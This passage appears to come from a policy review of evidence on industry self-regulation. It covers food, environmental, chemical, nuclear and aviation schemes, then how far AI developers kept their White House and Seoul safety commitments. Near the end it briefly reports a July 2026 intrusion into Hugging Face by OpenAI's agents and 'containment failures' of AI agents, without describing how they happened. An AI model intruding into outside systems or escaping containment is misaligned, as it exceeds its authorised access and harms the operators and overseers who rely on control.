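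Governments set most of the reduction targets and left companies to decide whether to meet them, so many of the successful voluntary schemes were not strictly self-regulation. Of the 26 studies of government-set targets, 22 found an improvement. The record was weaker when industry set the terms. One of four industry targets failed to improve recipes, as did two of three broader strategies by manufacturers or retailers. Seven cases are too few to prove that industry sets easier targets, but they suggest that a voluntary rule's results depend on who writes it.

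Reformulating a product is probably easier for a company than limiting its marketing. A manufacturer can take some salt out of a soup and still sell it to the same customers, whereas the purpose of an advertising limit is to reduce sales. Outsiders can also check a recipe by reading the label or testing the product, so they can easily identify a company that ignores its target.

Part of the difference between the two food reviews comes from their methods. Packer and colleagues mostly included studies that compared products before and after a policy, and few of the comparisons between signatories and other companies that made marketing codes look so poor. An American study that made such a comparison for the advertising initiative found more sugar in the signatories' breakfast cereals. The initiative may have failed to improve recipes, or makers of sugary cereals may have been more likely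 to join.

The reformulation evidence has weaknesses too. Packer and colleagues also used vote counting, so a 1% cut in salt counted as much as a 30% cut, and they rated nearly all the studies as low quality. Companies may already have been changing their recipes because customers wanted healthier food. *Food marketing works and is an important target for public health action*, a commentary on related research, cites a review by Gressier and colleagues that also found mandatory reformulation more effective than voluntary reformulation.

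A larger British project reached a similar conclusion. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and policy processes of regulatory, voluntary and partnership policies* (Blanchard, Ray and colleagues, 2024) drew on 483 studies of food policy and 14 earlier reviews. Most of the regulation in those reviews was effective, apart from taxes on salty food. Voluntary action generally reduced salt and trans fats, though legal bans on trans fats looked more promising. Voluntary calorie labels on menus and broad pledges by large retailers had mixed results.

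Blanchard and colleagues also examined 17 studies of seven partnerships between governments and food companies, and found that the partnerships had achieved little. For purely commercial schemes, they selected 16 studies. All of these compared participants with non-participants, so they also have the problem that the two groups of companies may differ in other ways. None measured what people bought or ate.

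### Voluntary environmental programmes

Governments and trade bodies also run programmes that encourage firms to cut pollution by more than the law requires. Firms that join can gain a better reputation and learn cheaper ways of working. According to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), the US Environmental Protection Agency spent $69 million on such programmes in one year, about 1.6% of its budget.

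The same article describes a meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of nine studies from 1999 to 2007, covering more than 30,000 firms. It found that participants had worse environmental performance than non-participants. One explanation they gave was that the programmes set weak goals. Another is adverse selection, which researchers have also described in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. If dirtier firms were more likely to join, the result doesn't show that joining made them worse, though membership was still a poor sign of a clean company.

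Outside checks may change which firms join. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and independent auditors certify the companies that meet it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the standard attracted factories with better environmental records and that their performance improved further after they adopted it. Earlier evaluations of programmes without independent verification had not found that better performers joined or that members improved more after joining. A firm that expects to fail an audit has less reason to apply, so audits can keep out the worst performers as well as push the rest to improve.

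A study of one standard can't establish that verification caused the difference, because ISO 14001 differs from other programmes in many ways. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* that research has been inconclusive partly because most studies look at one programme, which makes it impossible to tell which of its rules mattered. Their meta-analysis combines 103 studies of 23 programmes to compare strict programmes with lax ones.

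There are also too few good studies of certified products, such as sustainable coffee or timber. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or economic benefits. The other eight don't prove that certification fails, since a study can miss a small effect. Still, many shoppers probably expect labels to deliver benefits more often than that.

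Coglianese and Nash (2016) synthesise research on voluntary environmental programmes in *Motivating Without Mandates* and conclude that any effects studies detect are generally small. They see such programmes as a modest supplement to regulation, and find that the most effective ones seem to depend on pressure from local communities and the threat of a law.

### The threat of legislation

A simple calculation shows why a threat might matter. Suppose that a law would cost an industry L, that the chance of the law is p if the industry does nothing, and that a voluntary code would reduce this chance to q. The code is worth its cost, C, to the industry as a whole if

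C < (p − q) × L.

If a law would cost an industry £100 million, and a voluntary code would reduce the chance of that law passing from 60% to 20%, the industry gains by spending up to £40 million on the code. If politicians have little interest in legislating, and the code would only reduce the chance from 10% to 5%, the industry should spend at most £5 million. A credible threat of legislation therefore makes firms willing to do more, though individual firms may still leave the expense to their rivals.

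The formula also shows the limits of such a threat. It leaves out harm, so an industry that cares only about cost will want the cheapest code that satisfies politicians, whether or not it protects anyone. Once the threat has passed, p is low even without the code, so firms have less reason to keep paying for it.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to threats. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, an American scheme to reduce releases of toxic chemicals. They found signs that firms cut pollution to avoid enforcement, consumer boycotts and new regulation, but no sign that firms did so to attract environmentally minded customers. They inferred these motives statistically, and firms that face strict enforcement may differ from others in ways the data don't record.

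The threat of a law does not always make companies follow a voluntary code. The British government threatened games companies with a loot box law in 2022, but two years later most popular games were still breaking the industry's disclosure rules. The companies may have doubted that a law would follow. WHO notes that the food industry generally opposes government restrictions and offers voluntary ones instead, which can be a way to prevent a strong law.

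Researchers have rarely tested whether such codes do better or worse than the laws they replace. In *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2013) did a scoping review of evaluations from public health and other fields to find out what effects such agreements had had and which conditions went with success. The English health department sponsored the review to help it evaluate the Public Health Responsibility Deal, its own set of agreements with companies. According to MCA Insight's *Report questions value of voluntary agreements*, a report for the review of the deal found "very little evidence" on whether voluntary agreements are more effective than compulsory approaches.

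### Whether codes are faster, reach further or lead to laws

Even if laws work better, defenders of voluntary schemes can argue that a code is useful while there is no law. Speed was one reason for the 33/50 programme. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, the Environmental Protection Agency set it up in 1991 amid interest in a quick, cheap and uncontroversial response to toxic pollution.

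The history of food advertising only partly supports this argument. The American and European pledges date from 2006 and 2007, when Britain was starting to phase in its legal restrictions, and Quebec's law is more than 25 years older. But the United States had an advertising code when it had no comparable law, so without the code American children would have had no protection of this kind.

The value of a code's head start over a law depends on whether the code delays the law. Suppose, using invented figures, that a code begins three years before a law could, and that the code cuts annual harm by 5% and the law by 30%. In those three years, the code prevents 15% of one year's harm (3 × 5%). Each year that the code delays the law allows an extra 25% of a year's harm (30% − 5%). If the delay exceeds 0.6 years, or about seven months, the code leads to more harm overall than having no code. A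 code that works nearly as well as the law could justify a much longer delay.

Many places without a law have voluntary schemes. By May 2022, according to WHO, 60 countries had adopted policies to restrict food marketing to children, but only 20 had mandatory ones. Supporters of certification say it can reward good producers in countries where the state regulates weakly. But the least evidence comes from those countries. All but one of the 44 food marketing studies came from high-income countries. Voluntary codes for factories also tend to work better where labour law is strong. Laws can have effects abroad too. For example, Chinese rules on loot box odds may have affected games sold in Britain.

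WHO describes a modelling study estimating that self-regulation of food marketing would cost less than government regulation but would also achieve less. The lower benefit came from an assumption that fewer companies would comply with self-regulation, so the study isn't evidence that compliance is lower.

Some voluntary codes have been followed by laws. The American toy makers' safety standard later became mandatory, and South Korea replaced its games industry's self-regulation with a legal duty to disclose loot box odds. In both countries, officials could draw on rules that companies already knew. But these cases don't show that the codes made laws more likely or brought them forward, and alcohol producers have used their codes to argue against legislation. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how soon similar countries with and without codes passed laws, and none of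 these reviews includes that comparison.

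## Self-regulation in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Writers on AI safety often look for lessons in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, where a single failure can kill many people. The evidence on these industries comes from case studies and statistical studies of data on firms, not from systematic reviews. The best data are on American chemical plants, where the industry's main voluntary programme doesn't seem to have made members cut pollution any faster than other firms. Nuclear operators and airlines have impressive safety records, but public regulators also supervise them, so it is hard to tell how much their own schemes contribute.

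### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) says that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

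The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as emergencies, transport and pollution. The codes required companies to adopt procedures without specifying the results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

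Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may act together.

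### Who joined, and what happened to their pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, the government's public record of toxic emissions, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported:

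relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A positive result means that a plant was dirtier than similar plants.

Participants tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and to depend more on chemicals. They also had higher relative emissions, and more of their plants were in heavily polluting branches of the industry. Adverse selection would produce this pattern. If outsiders can't see how much effort each member makes, all members share the same good reputation, and the firms with the worst records gain most from it. As poor performers join, membership becomes a weaker sign of good conduct, so cleaner firms have less reason to join. A separate danger is moral hazard, where firms make less effort once membership has relieved the pressure on them.

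But the 1990 figures don't show that dirty firms joined in order to hide, because many participants already belonged to the trade association when it introduced Responsible Care and had not chosen the programme in the way that a new member would. Firms that joined later are a better test, and they too were dirtier than non-members. But so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign of a rush of dirty firms into the programme or of clean firms out of it. Members were clearly worse than average at the start, but it is less clear why.

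To test the programme's effect, King and Lenox compared how fast firms cut their emissions before and after 1990. Among non-members, the annual rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points. The rise among members was 9.1 points smaller:

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points.

The gap was similar when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members did become cleaner, but they improved hardly any faster than before the programme.

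This comparison could be unfair to Responsible Care. Members may already have made the cheapest improvements, or reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms outside it and pushed them to improve. That would have reduced pollution while making members look worse by comparison.

Another problem is that firms choose whether to join, and their choice may depend on how hard they would find it to cut pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana may end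 up in the programme for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. If many plants are in this position, researchers can estimate the programme's effect with less distortion from firms' own choices.

Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among firms in the programme and by 2.6% among other firms. This advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for differences between plants and for firms' reasons for joining. An earlier version of their study found no average reduction in pollution for a given plant size, and some of its calculations showed an increase of 7% to 9%.

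The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that participating in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across all the plants, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that a firm doesn't spread cleaner technology from one of its plants to the others. If Dow developed a better process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the local pressure in New Jersey would affect pollution in Louisiana directly, and the estimate would be wrong. The researchers tested their assumptions statistically, but such tests can't fully confirm them. The average effect also changed from roughly zero to 15.9% between the two versions. The finding that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution is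 therefore more secure than the finding that it increased pollution.

The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable conclusion about membership in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. One possible reason is that a company pays for much of the damage from an accident at its own plant, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. A code that teaches managers how to prevent accidents would then be useful to the company even if nobody enforced it.

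### Adding outside certification

The association changed the programme in the years after King and Lenox's study. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. The defender also cited the programme's formal recognition at a world summit on sustainable development, which suggests that it had earned a good reputation whether or not its members polluted less. From 2005 every participant had to be certified by an independent body, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

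King later took a more favourable view of the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that effective schemes need impartial evaluation, often by third parties, as well as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law.

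The two pollution studies cannot show whether certification worked, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. The results for ISO 14001, the certified environmental standard, give some reason for optimism. But a certifier can only check what a code requires, so if the code requires a pollution programme but sets no target, a company can pass while its emissions stay the same.

### How the nuclear institute works

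American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The institute is private and supplements the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member and follows the institute's practices.

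INPO sends teams to inspect plants, and some of the inspectors have operated reactors. It also collects data from each plant on equipment, power output and safety events, and combines them into indicators and indexes. A company can use these to compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry, according to Jeff Place, who works for INPO (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026). If a review or the continuous monitoring reveals a large enough gap in performance, INPO records an "area for improvement".

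Responsible Care also relied on comparison and embarrassment, but nuclear operators have stronger reasons to respond. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, effectively makes them insure one another, so an accident at one plant can cost all of them money. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger who admires the institute, says a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

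The commission can also act on what INPO finds, so INPO doesn't need the power to close a reactor itself. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Devanney, by contrast, gives the industry most of the credit and considers INPO's inspectors far more capable than the commission's staff. The two views are partly compatible, because experienced operators may be better at finding faults even if it takes the threat of a shutdown to make a reluctant company fix them. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation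 (Claims Journal, 2010).

### How much credit the institute deserves

The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since the institute began. That is encouraging, but serious accidents are so rare that a clean record proves little. Suppose, as an invented example, that without INPO there would be a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of 40 years without one would still be

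0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45, or 45%.

Smaller failures happen more often, so they give researchers more data. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects. The study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place told the outlet that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation also saves companies money.

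It is still hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator is a member and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a programme at the same time. Federal regulation and plant operators' own experience also changed after 1979, and either could explain part of the improvement.

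INPO's universal membership may not last, because several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. E&E News reports that some developers are not convinced they need that level of cooperation. If they stay out, researchers will have non-members to compare with members, although differences in reactor design would make the comparison difficult. AI companies are also investing in the nuclear suppliers meant to power their data centres, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that the resulting conflicts of interest could weaken operators' safety culture. The report also criticises plans to speed up licensing by using language models to draft regulatory documents.

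### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American pilots can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets the industry learn about failures that cause no damage. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it after he briefly entered controlled airspace without clearance. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter.

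NASA protects the identity of people who report, and it can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can punish pilots, gives limited immunity for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes. Individual reports stay confidential, but anyone can use the database and read the bulletins that describe what went wrong, so other pilots can learn from them.

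The industry also works with the FAA in joint safety teams, such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, where airlines, manufacturers and unions study accident data with government officials and agree on measures to prevent similar accidents. This approach grew out of older work on crashes. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* gives the example of pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. Investigators found the pattern, and the industry installed warning systems.

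A public body runs the reporting system and the regulator takes part in the safety teams, so neither is pure self-regulation. The immunity also depends on the FAA, because an airline can't promise its pilots that the government won't punish them. As with nuclear power, it is hard to measure how much these arrangements contributed to safety, because aircraft, training and regulation improved over the same decades.

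### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for applying four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power to AI. They base these lessons on case histories, incident statistics and expert assessments. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI firms' expertise and resources to deal with new risks without overburdening the firms, but they do not propose that companies replace the state. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, and two are for national regulators.

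The analogy is stronger if AI development shares the conditions that helped the older schemes. According to King and Lenox, Rees stresses the small number of companies in the nuclear institute and the regulator in the background. A shared reputation and measurable failures also seem to have mattered.

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, which should make it easier for them to agree on rules and notice who breaks them. But regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that AI developers, by contrast, face intense commercial pressure and could end up in a race to the bottom on safety. Joint testing and shared information might reduce the danger, but companies may avoid both for fear of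 antitrust law, which also restrained the chemical association. Felstead thinks American antitrust policy can allow safety work without giving up its core principles, though the companies would still be rivals. Accascina points out that AI development also can't be confined to the members of a club, because anyone with a model and enough computing power can do it.

AI developers probably do share a reputation to some extent, since an accident at one company could lead to laws that bind them all. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but Responsible Care didn't reduce their pollution. King and Lenox explain that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. Nuclear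 operators also share the financial cost of an accident, which better public relations can't remove. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers' proposals to base AI liability rules on nuclear law, which makes operators liable for accidents and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

The third condition, that failures can be measured, is harder for AI to meet. An emergency shutdown or a near miss between aircraft is a fairly clear event, and the engineers who investigate it usually understand the machine. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) notes that AI failures depend heavily on where and how people use a system, and that their causes are difficult to work out from what an observer can see. Outsiders detect some failures. For example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an intrusion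 by OpenAI's agents on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. But outsiders may not notice a failure that stays inside a developer's own systems.

One attempt to copy aviation is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026 by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it would let organisations learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain failures of AI agents and keep detailed records of them.

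Accascina supports the idea but objects that no public body would fill NASA's role. Governments could only observe, without any control, and a company might claim that embarrassing information is too dangerous to publish. He would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. In the comments, a reader named Justin Philip Flores raised a more basic objection. Pilots report mistakes because they get limited immunity in return, and he doubts that lawmakers would offer the same to AI companies after the containment failures of summer 2026. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

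American AI developers differ most from nuclear operators and airlines on the last condition, a regulator in reserve. They don't need an operating licence that an agency could withdraw, so an AI version of INPO would have no such agency to give its evidence to if a dangerous member refused to change. Creating one also has risks. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes, including nuclear and chemical ones, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep out small firms. INPO's experience suggests reducing these risks by having industry experts do most of the inspection and the state step in when a company ignores them. But this requires a regulator that can understand the experts' evidence and has the legal power to act on it.

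## How far AI developers have kept their published commitments

AI developers have promised governments that they will test their models, protect them from theft, label AI-generated images and publish safety policies. Outsiders can't inspect most of this work, so researchers have judged the promises mainly from documents the companies chose to publish. Those documents confirm about half of what the companies promised the White House in 2023. Most signatories of a 2024 pledge made in Seoul have published the safety frameworks they promised, but some have not.

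### Reviews that list tools without measuring compliance

Reviews of voluntary AI instruments have mostly catalogued the instruments, whereas reviews of food and alcohol codes could draw on dozens of compliance studies. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) is a scoping review of practical help for organisations that want to use AI ethically in health care. From 4,284 records, it included 17 earlier reviews, nine of which were about AI in general. Each of the 17 covered between 6 and 121 checklists, toolkits, frameworks or similar aids.

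Most of these tools are for people who design and build AI systems, and few help anyone monitor or audit a system already in use. Only three of the 17 reviews reported who made the tools. In those three, private companies were especially active, closely followed by academics.

Kijewski and colleagues give no compliance rate, and they found little evidence that the tools work. In one of the 17 reviews, no tool came with an account of how its makers had checked that it was valid and usable in practice. Kijewski and colleagues also cite a count by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 AI ethics documents.

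RAND Europe studied labels, certificates and codes of conduct for AI, using published literature, expert contributions and interviews. It found that many schemes were not yet widely used and recommended evaluating them over time, but it did not report how many companies complied with any of them. It prepared the study for Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments view voluntary schemes, though RAND says it kept full editorial control. Both teams finished their searches before July 2023, when the first companies made their promises to the White House.

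### Thirty questions about eight promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, comes closer to a compliance audit. Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

1. test their models by having people try to make them misbehave (red-teaming);
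2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect model weights, the trained parameters that anyone who stole them could use to run the model;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly what their models can and can't do;
7. study risks to society;
8. apply AI to major social problems.

The White House text does not specify what would count as keeping these promises, so Wang and colleagues used its wording to break them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question. Across 16 companies, that made 480 answers.

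The researchers gathered each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for further material on each company for every indicator, and read the results. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and journalism.

Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 363 (75.6%). If each had said yes at random to about half the questions, they would have agreed about half the time, so their agreement was well above chance. Still, the other 117 answers depended on how the whole team settled disagreements in discussion, often about what a vague promise meant.

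A company's score is the share of the 30 questions that received a yes. OpenAI came first and Apple last:

25 ÷ 30 = 83.3%, and 4 ÷ 30 = 13.3%.

The average score was 53%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. No company met the indicator about helping citizens understand AI.

Every question counts equally, so promises with more questions have more influence on the total. Public reporting has seven of the 30 questions, and the security of model weights has three. A company could therefore raise its total more by reporting thoroughly on its model than by protecting the model against theft.

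Companies did worst on securing model weights. They were scored on whether they described their cybersecurity practices, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the weights to staff who needed it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three, and only Anthropic reported an insider-threat programme. The average was 17%. The paper's results section also gives 22.9%, which must be a mistake, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had met two indicators, the average would be only 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

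In the published results, the commitment with the next lowest average score was to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Companies averaged 34.4%, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these low scores, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

### Why a score is not a compliance rate

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each security question, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show how well the companies that disclose less protect their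 models.

Some promises were also a poor fit for some companies. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few model weights to protect. The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4, so an early signatory whose best model had not surpassed GPT-4 could argue that the promises did not yet apply to it.

The points that companies did get can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had all joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only seven got the further point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks.

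The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would do that anyway to attract customers. Measuring the pledge's effect would require scores on the same indicators from before July 2023 and from companies that never signed. In a hypothetical example, if signatories went from 12 indicators to 16 while similar non-signatories went from 8 to 11, the pledge would account for about one extra indicator (4 − 3), assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved equally. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

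In an earlier check, a year after the first promises, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but gave less evidence that they had shared information or reported publicly. The two checks had largely similar results, though both rely on companies' own accounts.

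### Why early signatories and Forum members scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the gap reflects differences between the companies that signed first and those that signed later rather than an effect of signing.

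The gap is even wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group. Its six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

However, the six members are also the July 2023 signatories, apart from Inflection, which never joined. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. This suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one company. It is also unclear whether membership caused the members' higher scores, because Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, and the members are mostly large companies with plenty of staff to document their work.

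Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because companies got the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum. But that is only one point out of 30, so it can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap.

The Forum's members look better than other companies, unlike the members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But King and Lenox measured emissions, while Wang and colleagues measured published evidence. A careless company with a good communications department could do well on published evidence but badly on emissions.

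### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The White House scores describe companies as they were at the end of 2024. The newer Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check because they required a document. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework that explained how it measured the risks of its most advanced models and which risks it would consider intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level, and it would release details of its thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

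The British government added further organisations to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives the number of later signatories as four, for a total of 20. METR also keeps a list of the results, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the December 2025 version, the 20 companies fell into these groups.

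| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) had complied, or 14 (70%) if IBM and Samsung count. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. An earlier version of METR's list recorded Nvidia's framework as missing and xAI's as a draft, so some companies published or finalised their frameworks after most of the others. METR does not give reasons in the list for the missing frameworks.

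Two of the six, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (listed by METR under its former name, Zhipu AI), were still missing in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished gathering evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). By then they were more than a year late. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, suggests that Z.ai leaves safety largely to Chinese regulation, but that can't explain Mistral's failure to publish.

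The compliance rate also covers only companies that signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed. They have not published frameworks, which breaks no commitment, but their absence reduces the scheme's coverage.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise. METR says that listing a document does not mean it endorses the contents. The expert reviewers for the Safety Index found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Companies can answer that the Seoul promise required thresholds but did not require them to be numerical. xAI has less of a defence, because the reviewers found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

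Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is even harder. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had implemented most of their policies and safeguards, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's work was still in progress. The institute says it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented such changes as the main news from the index.

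### Other missing documents

Some companies have promised further documents in their own frameworks. Meta, for example, says it will publish a model specification, which describes how it intends its models to behave, and then report how well they follow it. In June 2026 it had not published one for Muse Spark, the model the institute assessed. The wording the institute quotes has no deadline, so Meta could say the document is still to come. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed specifications.

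The promise to share information about risks is even harder to track from outside. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to tell each other about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

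OpenAI's record on sharing information looks different depending on the question asked. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for sharing information with the government because it had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models. In the survey for the Safety Index, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Both findings can be accurate, since letting officials test a model is different from promising to notify them of an incident.

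### What the newer indices measure

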